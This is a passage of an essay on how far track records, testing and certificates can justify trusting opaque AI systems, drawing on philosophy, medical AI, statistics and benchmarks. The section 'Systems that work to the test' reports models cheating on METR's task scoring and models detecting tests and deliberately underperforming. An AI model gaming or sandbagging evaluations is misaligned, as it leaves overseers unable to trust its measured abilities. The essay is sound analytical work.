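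So reliabilists and their critics can agree that a long, well-checked track record gives some justification for believing an unexplained answer. A person who installs a language model and believes its first answer is in a worse position, and perhaps worse than Norman's, since it is common knowledge that such models sometimes make things up.

### Which track record counts?

Suppose a model has answered 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly, including 190 of the 200 on algebra. Twenty of the algebra questions were about inequalities, and it got 12 of those right. A user now gives it another inequality to solve. The model's success rate is 90 per cent overall, 95 per cent on algebra and 60 per cent on inequalities. All three figures are correct, and the new question belongs to all three groups.

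Philosophers call this the generality problem. Goldman recognised it in 1979, because he needed each belief to come from one type of process with a definite success rate, but every process belongs to many types. Choosing the narrowest type does not help, because a sufficiently narrow type has only one instance and is therefore either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable. The twenty inequalities are more like the new question than the other 980 are, but a success rate based on twenty cases is more likely to mislead by chance.

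Goldman tentatively suggested that the relevant types should not depend on what a belief is about. This would exclude "believing whatever the Pope asserts" as a type, so Catholics would not be automatically justified if the Pope happened to be infallible. But it would also exclude "this model on algebra", and a user of the model most needs to know how its reliability varies by subject.

Knowing something about how a system works can help predict where it will fail. Someone who knows the sealed box's rule can work out which numbers, like 341, it wrongly calls prime. Researchers who found that some models look only one digit ahead when adding could predict which sums would cause trouble. A tester who grouped the sums by length might have missed the pattern. Without such knowledge, a cautious user can assume the lowest plausible success rate or test the model on more inequalities.

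The same uncertainty arises when a system moves to a new place. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched local doctors' judgement. Its American track record was therefore a poor guide to how acceptable its advice would be elsewhere, though the disagreement does not prove that the system was wrong.

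### Computational reliabilism

Scientists had to deal with opaque results before language models existed, because a simulation of the climate or an epidemic goes through far more steps than anyone could follow. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that researchers can still be justified in believing a simulation's results if it is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism and give four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable.

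The strongest source of evidence that a simulation is reliable is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations of the mathematical model, and validation compares its results with measurements. Another source is robustness, where models with different structures give the same result. Durán and Formanek describe a comparison of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other represented populations connected by travel. If such models agree, the result is less likely to come from a peculiarity of either. A third source is the past success of the simulation's methods. The fourth is expert knowledge, which is fairly weak by itself because experts have their own idiosyncrasies.

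Each kind of evidence needs its own support. For example, if a simulation relies on random numbers and the program that generates them produces a hidden pattern, the simulation's results may be worthless. Durán and Formanek therefore expect researchers to give reasons for trusting their verification methods, whereas Goldman does not require believers to know that the processes that form their beliefs are reliable. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

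Durán later extended the view to machine learning and grouped the indicators of reliability into three types. The first is technical performance, including accuracy, the handling of data and behaviour on unfamiliar cases. The second is the connection with established science, such as whether the developers used accepted theories and consulted experts in the field. The third is scrutiny by a wider community, through debate, replication and further experiments. He compares this with our trust in microscopes, which depends on the laws of optics, the observer's training and other scientists' ability to accept or reject an observation.

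None of these indicators requires anyone to trace how a particular input led to a particular output, so a system can be both reliable and opaque. Some do require information about how people built the system, which a company may keep secret. Durán's definition also requires developers to have used the indicators, but does not require users to know about them. Someone who relies on a well-tested system without knowing anything about the tests therefore seems to be in Norman's position again.

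Durán insists that accuracy alone is not enough. His main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to separate criminals from other people using about 1,850 identity photographs. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of the chance that the network ranks a random photograph from one group above a random photograph from the other. Durán misreads this score as meaning that the network classified about 95 per cent of the photographs correctly.

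When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent. This suggests that it had originally learned a real difference between the two sets of photographs, but that difference may have had nothing to do with crime. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West pointed out that the two sets came from different kinds of sources, and that the network may have been detecting smiles. Random labels would also have removed any link between smiles and labels, so the test could not rule this out.

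Durán objects that the network has no connection with any accepted knowledge about crime, which is a social and legal category. This is a good reason to doubt the result. But if Wu and Zhang had taken all the photographs in the same way, the network's track record might also have exposed the fault, without any theory of crime.

### The demand to see inside

People who demand transparency want to know how a system reached its answer before they believe it. Durán describes a tool that explains a flu diagnosis by listing the symptoms that counted for it (sneezing and headache) and against it (the absence of fatigue). He objects that the functions that produced an answer cannot also justify it. This is true if the only evidence is that the system followed its own procedure, since the sealed box follows its procedure perfectly when it wrongly calls 341 prime. But seeing the procedure lets us check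 it against other things we know, which can reveal that it is faulty.

Rich Caruana and colleagues found that models trained on the hospital records of pneumonia patients predicted a low risk of death for those with asthma. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals treated these patients more intensively. A doctor who used the forecasts to decide who could safely go home might have sent away the people who most needed care. The doctor could not have seen this danger in the track record, because the forecasts were accurate for patients who received the usual treatment. The doctor with a forecast of relapse faces the same danger.

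The researchers noticed the problem because they could see what a model had learned about asthma, and they did not need a complete account of how it reached each forecast. Durán cites the case as one where accuracy and expertise were not enough, because physicians had assumed that the risks referred to patients with the same standard of care. So the example supports requiring that people know what a system relies on and what its forecasts mean, which is much less than full transparency.

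In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine itself has never met the demand for an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades although its mechanism remains uncertain. Doctors accept such treatments because there is evidence that they work. London thinks verifying a system's accuracy can matter more than explaining how it works when we know little about the causes involved. He recommends that hospitals carefully validate a system for each specific task.

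London is right that an unknown mechanism should not rule out a medical tool. But a drug trial provides different evidence from a record of correct forecasts. A randomised trial assigns the drug by chance, so it measures the effect of giving it. A record of forecasts shows how often they came true, but not whether patients do better when doctors act on them.

Researchers can run the same kind of trial on an opaque system. In Sweden's MASAI trial, about 106,000 women were screened for breast cancer with or without the help of AI. In results published in 2025, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and read 44 per cent fewer scans. Finding more cancers does not establish that fewer women will die, but the trial is much closer to the evidence for aspirin than a test of accuracy on old scans would be.

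### Can an opaque machine give mathematical knowledge?

A track record has a different weakness in mathematics, where people expect proof. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey ask when a computer's answer can give us a priori knowledge, which rests on reasoning rather than observation or experiment. They begin with the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. In the 1970s, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them, because the calculation was too long for people to do.

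The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that our knowledge of the four-color theorem was empirical, because it depended on the premise that carefully written programs usually give true results, which we can learn only from experience. Duede and Davey disagree, and develop an argument by Tyler Burge.

Burge's first premise concerns memory. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof may rely on her memory of having proved an earlier step. Burge holds that she is entitled to trust that memory without testing it first, unless she has a reason for doubt. She relies on her memory without adding "my memory is reliable" to the premises, a distinction Achilles missed. The theorem still follows from the mathematical reasoning she remembers, not from a claim about her brain.

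The next premise is that Appel and Haken's program carried out their own reasoning. They knew the method and how the code implemented it, and at any moment they could in principle have said which case the computer was checking and how. Duede and Davey call such a program mathematically transparent, and conclude that Appel and Haken were entitled to rely on it as the mathematician relies on her memory. They would lose that entitlement if they learned that the computer was faulty, but they did not need to prove beforehand that it was working. They had to test the program while writing it, but on this view the tests only established that it was a suitable tool, and the mathematical argument remained the reason for believing the theorem.

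An opaque neural network does not satisfy the second premise. Duede and Davey imagine one that learns from examples to tell whether four colours are enough for a given diagram, and makes no mistakes in testing. It then classifies all 1,834 diagrams as needing no more than four colours. (Appel and Haken's real task was more complicated, but this does not affect the argument.) We understand how the engineers trained the network, but not how it classifies a diagram, so we cannot say that it has done our reasoning for us. Its record gives us strong inductive support, the kind we get by generalising from past cases.

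Burge describes the human equivalent, a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius is right often enough, we have good reason to believe the next result, but Duede and Davey do not count that belief as mathematical knowledge. Hardy was in a similar position in 1913, when he believed many of Ramanujan's formulas and asked for proofs.

The last part of their argument adds a proof checker. Suppose the network also produces a formal proof, too long for any person to read. A program can confirm that the proof starts from accepted axioms and that every step follows an accepted rule. If this program is transparent, we can in principle say that it is now checking step 15,435 and that the step is an instance of modus ponens. The program checks the proof for us, as Appel and Haken's program did their casework for them. We therefore learn a priori that a correct proof exists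 and that the theorem is true, even though the proof came from an opaque source.

The weakest point in Duede and Davey's argument is the comparison with memory. They say that a thermometer is not like memory, because trusting it goes beyond reasoning. A critic could say the same of a computer, which is also a physical instrument outside the mathematician's head. And few people who rely on a proof checker have read its code, so most of them take others' word that it is transparent.

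The argument also concerns the kind of support we have for an answer, not how strong it is. A transparent program running on bad hardware could be wrong more often than an opaque network with an excellent record. The proof checker clearly adds a test of the particular answer, which avoids the generality problem. Because the checker examines this proof rather than the network's past performance, nobody has to decide whether the theorem belongs to topology or to the network's harder questions.

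### Protein shapes and the weather

No proof checker can confirm a prediction about the physical world. Two sciences still accept predictions from opaque systems, largely because they can test those predictions unusually well.

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape. Since 1994, researchers have tested methods of predicting these shapes in CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured, or are about to measure, but have not published. Entrants receive only the sequence of molecules, and independent assessors compare their predictions with the measured shapes.

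Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 protein structure prediction contest by a wide margin. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reported a typical error of 0.96 ångströms in backbone position, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. In the 2024 contest, the assessors found that entrants had predicted the overall fold of every protein domain (a part of a protein that folds as a unit). Predicting how several proteins fit together was still harder, so a success rate for domains does not carry over to complexes.

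Conventional weather forecasts come from programs that solve equations for the movement of air and heat. Newer systems are neural networks that learn from about forty years of past weather. Price and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, trained a network called GenCast on data up to 2018 and tested it on 2019. It did better than the leading conventional system on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 measures, which covered different weather variables, altitudes and forecast lengths. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that conventional system, began issuing forecasts from its own neural network as well. The centre reported improvements of up to 20 per cent on some measures.

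Weather forecasting is well suited to testing an opaque system because it provides thousands of cases a day, the outcome is known within about two weeks, and the forecast does not change the weather. CASP has fewer cases, but the answers already exist or soon will, and no entrant can see or alter them. In both, someone other than the developer can score the results.

These advantages are smaller for rare events. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that a leading conventional model still did better than several networks at forecasting record heat, cold and wind. A network's success rate on weather in general therefore differs from its success rate on record-breaking weather, which matters most to someone deciding whether to evacuate a town. Record-breaking weather is by definition scarce both in the data the networks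 learn from and in the track record people use to judge them.

The doctor has none of these advantages when the box forecasts a relapse. A clinic may see only a few dozen similar patients. If she gives one of them extra treatment and he stays well, she cannot tell from his case whether the treatment worked or the box was wrong.

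## How much can testing a system show about its next answer?

The doctor cannot look inside the box, but if it has made no mistakes so far, she can calculate how strongly that record supports trusting its next answer. The calculation uses only the number of questions and the number of mistakes, so it works for any system, opaque or not.

### What a flawless test rules out

Suppose a system gives wrong answers to a fraction p of some kind of question, and a tester picks n questions of that kind independently at random. The chance that all n answers are correct is (1 − p)^n. If the system is wrong on 1 per cent of questions, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. So after 300 correct answers, either the error rate is below about 1 per cent or the tester has seen a result that had less than a one in twenty chance of happening.

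We set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for p, which gives the bound p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for any n. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n when n is large. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons when some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. By this rule, a surgeon who has lost no patients in 60 operations can claim only that the risk of death is below about 5 per cent.

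After 300 answers with no mistakes, the bound on the error rate is 0.99 per cent. After 30,000 it is one in 10,000, and after 3 billion it is one in a billion. At one question a second, the first test would take five minutes, the second a little over eight hours, and the third 95 years.

Statisticians say that such a bound holds with 95 per cent confidence. This figure describes how often the method works, not the probability that a particular box meets the bound. To calculate that probability, we also need to know what boxes are usually like. Suppose a workshop makes perfect boxes and faulty ones that err on 1 per cent of questions. If half its boxes are faulty, a box that has answered 300 questions correctly has about a 5 per cent chance of being faulty. If 99 in 100 are faulty, the chance after the same test is 83 per cent.

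*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends including such background knowledge in the calculation. The alternative is to use a formula meant to represent having no background knowledge, but these formulas can give different results. After 300 correct answers, one common formula gives a 1 in 302 chance of an error on the next question, and another gives 1 in 602.

A single failure also lowers the pass rate that a test can establish. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which a language model had to follow about 43,700 events through a very long text, and passed only if it read every one correctly. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the model would pass at least 99 per cent of the time required 299 texts without a failure. One failure in 299 would have lowered that minimum pass rate to 98.4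 per cent. With one failure allowed, showing 99 per cent required 473 texts.

The researchers counted each text as one trial because errors within a text may be connected, and treating the 43,700 events as separate tests would have exaggerated the evidence. Before the run began, they also fixed the random choices used to generate the texts. Otherwise, a tester could start again after every mistake and report only the flawless attempt. A box with an error rate of 1 per cent would probably produce at least one flawless set of 300 answers in twenty attempts.

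### Failures too rare to test for

Some systems have to be far more reliable than this. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software for uses such as aircraft control, where designers may require a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing, so a tester would need over a million years to see one failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

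Correcting errors as they appear does not solve the problem, because each correction creates a new program whose reliability is unknown. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after they removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

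They concluded that engineers must either accept a lower standard of reliability or give up trying to establish it by experiment. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also found that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be justified scientifically. Engineers still use such tests, however. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly for the most critical software, while conceding that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

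Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day in use, but a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from over a million years to about 16 months. A company can collect answers from a language model quickly by running thousands of copies at once. But Butler and Finelli point out that somebody has to determine whether each answer is right, which may take longer than producing it. A person who spent one minute marking each of 3 billion answers would need about 5,700 years without a break.

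Most tests of language models are tiny by comparison. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the bound to AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts for testing whether a model produces harmful replies. If a model produces none, the bound on its rate of harmful replies to such prompts is 0.57 per cent. This is useful evidence about common failures. Suppose we initially think rates of 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent are equally likely. After 520 harmless replies, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 to about 7 per cent. But if the two possible rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, it falls only to about 44 per cent, so the test gives little evidence about which is right.

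Rare failures matter because companies use models on a large scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If one reply in a million is dangerous, a billion queries a day will produce about a thousand dangerous replies. A test of 30,000 queries would have a 97 per cent chance of producing none.

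Jones and colleagues try to get more information from each query than a pass or a fail. A model picks its words partly at random, so a query that produced a harmless reply may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. The researchers estimate this chance for each query in a test, then use the pattern in the ten highest estimates to predict the highest value in a much larger set. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. This is impressive for such a small sample, but the forecasts do not guarantee an upper limit on the risk. They depend on ten values that another sample might change, and they assume that users will send the same kinds of query as the testers.

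### From an average to a single answer

A low error rate describes many answers taken together, but a user wants to know whether to believe a particular one. Conformal prediction attaches a guarantee to each new answer without requiring any knowledge of how the system works.

Suppose a model gives a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question. We test it on 99 questions whose answers we know and record the probability it gives to the correct option for each. Say the fifth lowest of these 99 numbers is 0.08. For a new question, we list every option to which the model gives at least 0.08. The list omits the correct option only if the model gives that option less than 0.08, which would rank the new question among the lowest five of the 100. If the new question is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places, so the list contains the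 correct option at least 95 per cent of the time.

This guarantee holds even for a bad model, but a bad model's lists will be long. A list of all four options is certain to include the right one, but it gives the user no information about which one that is.

Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, extend the method to written replies, which may contain several claims. They have another language model score the claims, and accept a reply only if the product of the scores is above a threshold. They set the threshold using questions on which they can measure the errors, and allow the system to decline to answer. The average error then stays below a chosen limit.

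The guarantee is an average over questions. If four-fifths of questions are easy and the system gets 99 per cent of them right, but only 79 per cent of the hard ones, it is right 95 per cent of the time overall, as promised. Yet a user with a hard question has about a one in five chance of getting a wrong answer. A stronger guarantee would be possible if each score were the true probability that a claim is correct, given that the earlier claims are correct. Emmenegger and colleagues say that scores this accurate are generally impossible to achieve.

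*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) set a confidence threshold for each of several languages so that no more than 5 per cent of the accepted answers would be wrong. On fresh data, the error rate exceeded 5 per cent in about half the combinations of language and data sample, which is roughly what we should expect when a threshold aims at an average and results scatter around it. A stricter procedure can certify that the error rate is below the target, but the system then leaves many questions unanswered. With 500 labelled examples, gpt-6-luna could handle only 24 per cent of English requests under this procedure, and an average of 6 per cent in the other languages.

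Another approach is to train a model to predict which answers are correct. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on eight language models' answers to thousands of questions, with each answer marked right or wrong. It learned to estimate the probability that a new answer was correct. For the two models they examined most closely, these probabilities differed from the actual proportions of correct answers by an average of less than 3 percentage points.

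Xiao and colleagues also found that models had no advantage in predicting their own mistakes. Llama3-70B, trained to predict which questions it would answer correctly, was right 77.6 per cent of the time. A different model, Qwen2.5-72B, was right 78.2 per cent of the time on the same task. Their small predictor did well because it was trained on models' results across many questions, so its estimates are a more detailed track record.

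The predictor also has the weaknesses of a track record. On a new set of questions, the average gap between its probabilities and the actual proportions of correct answers rose to 10.5 points, compared with 2.3 for a predictor trained on that set. The researchers reduced the gap to 3.1 points by adjusting the predictor with 5 per cent of the new set's marked answers. Even a well-adjusted estimate of 90 per cent means only that nine in ten of the answers given that estimate are correct, so it still faces the generality problem of choosing which answers to group together.

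Users without such a predictor have less evidence about whether an answer is right. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a language model running on a user's own device gave an average confidence of about 99 per cent, whether or not it was right. The length of a reply did not help to spot errors on factual questions and helped moderately on arithmetic problems. Asking the same question five times and comparing the replies worked better on both, but a model that makes the same mistake every time will pass that check.

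### A conjecture with 906 million confirmations

All these methods depend on conditions that may not hold. One of the simplest mistakes is to treat a very large number of successes as proof that every case will succeed.

In 1919 the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya conjectured that among the whole numbers from 1 up to any limit of 2 or more, those with an even number of prime factors never outnumber those with an odd number. Repeated factors count each time, so 4 = 2 × 2 and 6 = 2 × 3 are even, while 7 and 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 are odd. The number 1 has no prime factors, so it counts as even. Up to 10 there are five numbers of each type: 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10 are even, and 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 are odd.

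The pattern holds for every limit up to 906,150,256 and fails at 906,150,257. The British mathematician Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that it must fail somewhere, more than twenty years before Minoru Tanaka identified the first failure. Most of the next 338,000 or so limits are failures too, but a tester who tried 300 limits chosen at random below a billion would miss that whole stretch about nine times in ten.

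The 3/n bound never reaches zero, so no number of successes on randomly chosen questions can show that a system is always right, unless the tester tries every possible question. The bound also requires random sampling. Mathematicians checked Pólya's conjecture from 2 upwards, so their results gave them no bound on how often it fails among larger numbers.

### When the questions change

Testing a system on one group of questions supports conclusions about that group. Hospitals learned this from a program that the American company Epic sold to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic developed it with records from three health systems. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test on about 27,700 patients at their own hospital.

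The Michigan team measured how often the program gave a higher risk score to a random hospital stay with sepsis than to a random one without it. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent, but the team found 63. At the alert level they examined, the program missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital stays. Part of the difference between Epic's figures and the team's may come from how each defined sepsis, which also matters to a hospital that wants to know what an alert means.

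Testing more patients in the original hospitals would have measured the program's accuracy there more precisely, but not its accuracy in other hospitals. A hospital that buys such a program needs to test it on its own patients, and again if its patients or its ways of treating them change. The owner of a language model has the same problem when users start asking about a new subject, or when the supplier replaces the model with a new version.

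### When the answer key is wrong

A tester also needs to know the right answers. If the answer key is wrong on 1 per cent of questions, the true error rate may be up to 1 percentage point higher or lower than the measured one. If a system's answers match the key on all 30,000 questions in a test, the upper bound on its error rate would normally be 0.01 per cent, but with this key it is about 1 per cent. More questions with the same rate of key errors would not bring the bound below that.

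A perfect score on a test whose answer key contains mistakes would be suspicious, because a system could earn it only by reproducing those mistakes. Most likely, the developers would have trained the system on the key.

Programming benchmarks illustrate the problem. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems based on bugs in real software. The system being tested writes a change to the program, and automatic tests check whether the change is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. In at least 59.4 per cent of them, the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Its audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, also found faults that year.

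The key can also accept wrong answers. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu ran the developers' full test suite on patches that the benchmark had counted as correct, and 7.8 per cent failed. In *UTBoost* (2025), Boxi Yu and colleagues generated additional tests and found 345 faulty patches that had passed the original tests.

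If the tests reject good patches, developers may underestimate their system and waste effort on problems it has already solved, and if the tests accept bad patches, users may install faulty software. Both mistakes can go unnoticed in the overall score because the first lowers it and the second raises it.

### Systems that work to the test

Even a test with the right kind of questions and a perfect answer key can mislead if the system behaves differently during the test. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the conditions of an official emissions test and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test thousands of times would have given the same false result.

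Language models can do well on a test by exploiting the way it is scored. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. In June 2026, the time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated, and METR did not regard the figures as robust.

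METR could count cheating as failure, which treats the model as unable to do a task it might have done honestly without the shortcut, or as success, which credits work a user would reject. Neither choice shows how often the model would do the work properly in ordinary use, where there may be no score to exploit. Kaur adds that models can detect some tests and deliberately do worse on them, so a result may reflect the test situation more than the model's usual behaviour.

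### Two rules with the same score

A system can also pass tests honestly by following a rule that nobody intended, as the sealed box does on every number up to 340. To expose such a rule, a tester needs a question on which the two rules give different answers, such as 341. It is hard to know where to look for one without some idea of what the unintended rule might be.

Researchers often call such an unintended rule a shortcut. John Zech and colleagues (2018) found a likely example when they trained a neural network to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only about 1 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health. Anyone who could tell where an X-ray came from could therefore make a good guess about pneumonia without looking at the lungs.

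A network could identify which of two institutions a chest X-ray came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A rule using only the institution would rank a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it 86 per cent of the time. The network trained to detect pneumonia did so 93 per cent of the time on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 82 per cent of the time on X-rays from Indiana. The decline does not prove that the network used the institution to detect pneumonia, since hospitals also differ in other ways, but the high score at the original institutions could not show whether it did.

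The 3/n bound still applies to a system that uses a shortcut, as long as the new questions come from the same source as the test questions. A network that recognises hospitals would keep doing well at those two hospitals while their patients and methods stayed the same. The shortcut becomes dangerous when the questions change, and the test does not show which changes matter.

Asking a system for the rule behind its answer can sometimes expose a shortcut. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes an experiment with ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few examples of how a grid changes, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. The models received the colours as digits, such as 8 for light blue.

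Mitchell's group also asked for the rule in words. When the models produced the correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, OpenAI's o3 gave a rule that did not fit the examples but happened to produce the correct grid. Google's Gemini gave a rule, based on the numerical values of the digits, that fitted all the examples but led to the wrong grid.

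The stated rules almost always matched the grids that the models produced, so Mitchell takes the rules as evidence of how the models solved the puzzles. This evidence is limited because a model could work out a description afterwards, as some of the models trained to sort numbers may have done. But the Gemini example shows that two rules can agree on every example a solver has seen and disagree on the next one, whether or not the model reported its method faithfully.

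### Could the system have memorised the answers?

The crudest way to pass a test is to store the answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation of up to an hour. It could pass any hour-long test of conversation by looking up its replies. Block used this example to argue that good answers alone cannot show that a machine is intelligent.

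Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, replies that such a machine is logically possible but could not exist in our universe. He begins with random sampling. Suppose a machine can handle at most half of all possible conversations, and a tester picks k of them at random. The chance that it handles more than three-quarters of the sample is less than e^(−k/16). For k = 100 this is about 1 in 500, and for k = 1,000 it is about 1 in 10^27. Success on a large random sample is very strong evidence that the machine can handle at least half of all possible conversations, including those nobody has tried.

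Shieber then asks how much space a machine would need to store replies to that many conversations. English text carries about one bit per character, so there are about 2^670, or roughly 10^201, sensible texts of 670 characters. By a generous estimate, the universe can store no more than 10^200 bits. A conversation of 670 characters, or about 140 words, is therefore too long for a table of replies, and people can speak that many words in less than a minute. Even if the universe could store 10^1000 times more than estimated, a conversation of about 800 words would be too long.

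The argument works only if the questions are random and the machine's builder does not know them in advance. A company that chooses the questions for its own demonstration can store the answers. A published benchmark has the same weakness, because its questions and answers can end up in a model's training text. But testers can often generate new questions. There are 10^40 ordered pairs of numbers with up to 20 digits, too many to store, so a system that multiplies randomly chosen pairs correctly must be calculating most of the answers.

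Shieber's argument rules out a table of stored answers, but not a short rule that is sometimes wrong. The sealed box cannot have stored an answer for each of the 9 × 10^299 numbers with 300 digits. Its remainder test is a general method that takes only a few lines of code. The test makes mistakes, but they are so rare among large numbers that random questions would almost never reveal them.

### Questions without an answer key

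So far the tester has always been able to mark the answers, even if the answer key contained mistakes. But people often want an opaque system to answer questions that nobody else can. If they can't check an answer directly, they have to judge it by the system's record on other questions.

Test questions differ from unsolved ones because somebody has already answered them. A mathematician might see a model correctly answer a thousand solved problems and then ask it about an unsolved one. The unsolved problem is probably harder, and it may have remained unsolved because the usual methods fail on it. Since it is not a random draw from the same collection, the thousand correct answers give no bound on the chance of an error. Similarly, checking Pólya's conjecture up to 906 million gave no such bound for larger numbers.

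In some fields, such as weather forecasting, the correct answer becomes known later. For the doctor's patient, that will be too late to guide the treatment.

Another possibility is to ask several systems and trust the answer they agree on, but how much this helps depends on whether their failures are independent. If three programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, two of them will fail at the same time only about three times in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for independence by running 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict.

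Language models are probably less independent than those programs, since developers train them on much of the same text. Xiao and colleagues found that different models tend to succeed on the same questions, so they also tend to fail on the same ones. We can measure how often models agree on a wrong answer only with questions whose answers we know.

Mitchell recalls Clever Hans, a horse in Germany who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official investigation concluded that his abilities were genuine, because he could answer even when his trainer was absent. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed if the questioner did not know the answer or if he could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been watching for small changes of expression that told him when to stop tapping. His correct answers came from tests in which the questioner knew the answer,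 so they did not show how he would do when nobody knew it.

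## Which answers can be checked without knowing how they were found?

One division is enough to check the sealed box's claim that p divides a certain 300-digit number, so nobody needs an answer key or the box's track record. People can check many other answers without knowing where they came from, including some that seem to need a long proof.

### Certificates and the class NP

A divisor p of a 300-digit number, other than 1 and the number itself, is a certificate that the number is not prime. Checking p by long division takes fewer than 25,000 single-digit multiplications, while trying every possible divisor could take 10^150 divisions.

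NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes NP in terms of a prover with a huge amount of time, who writes the certificate, and a verifier with little time, who reads it like a proof in a book, without asking the prover anything.

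The definition does not guarantee that a "no" answer can be checked quickly. Easwaran's (2009) *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* gives an example that we can restate using roads. Suppose we ask the box for a route that visits each of 50 towns exactly once. If it prints one, we check that every town appears once and that the 49 roads between them exist. If it replies that there is no such route, trying every order of the towns would mean checking about 3 × 10^64 of them, and nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would work for every map.

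A counterexample can be a certificate that a conjecture is false. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that it takes at least five positive fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found by a computer search that

27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5.

The equation 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵ is a counterexample to Euler's sum of powers conjecture. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that both sides equal 61,917,364,224. Some counterexamples are harder to check. Pólya's conjecture first fails at 906,150,257, which has only nine digits, but the obvious way to check this is to factorise every whole number up to that point.

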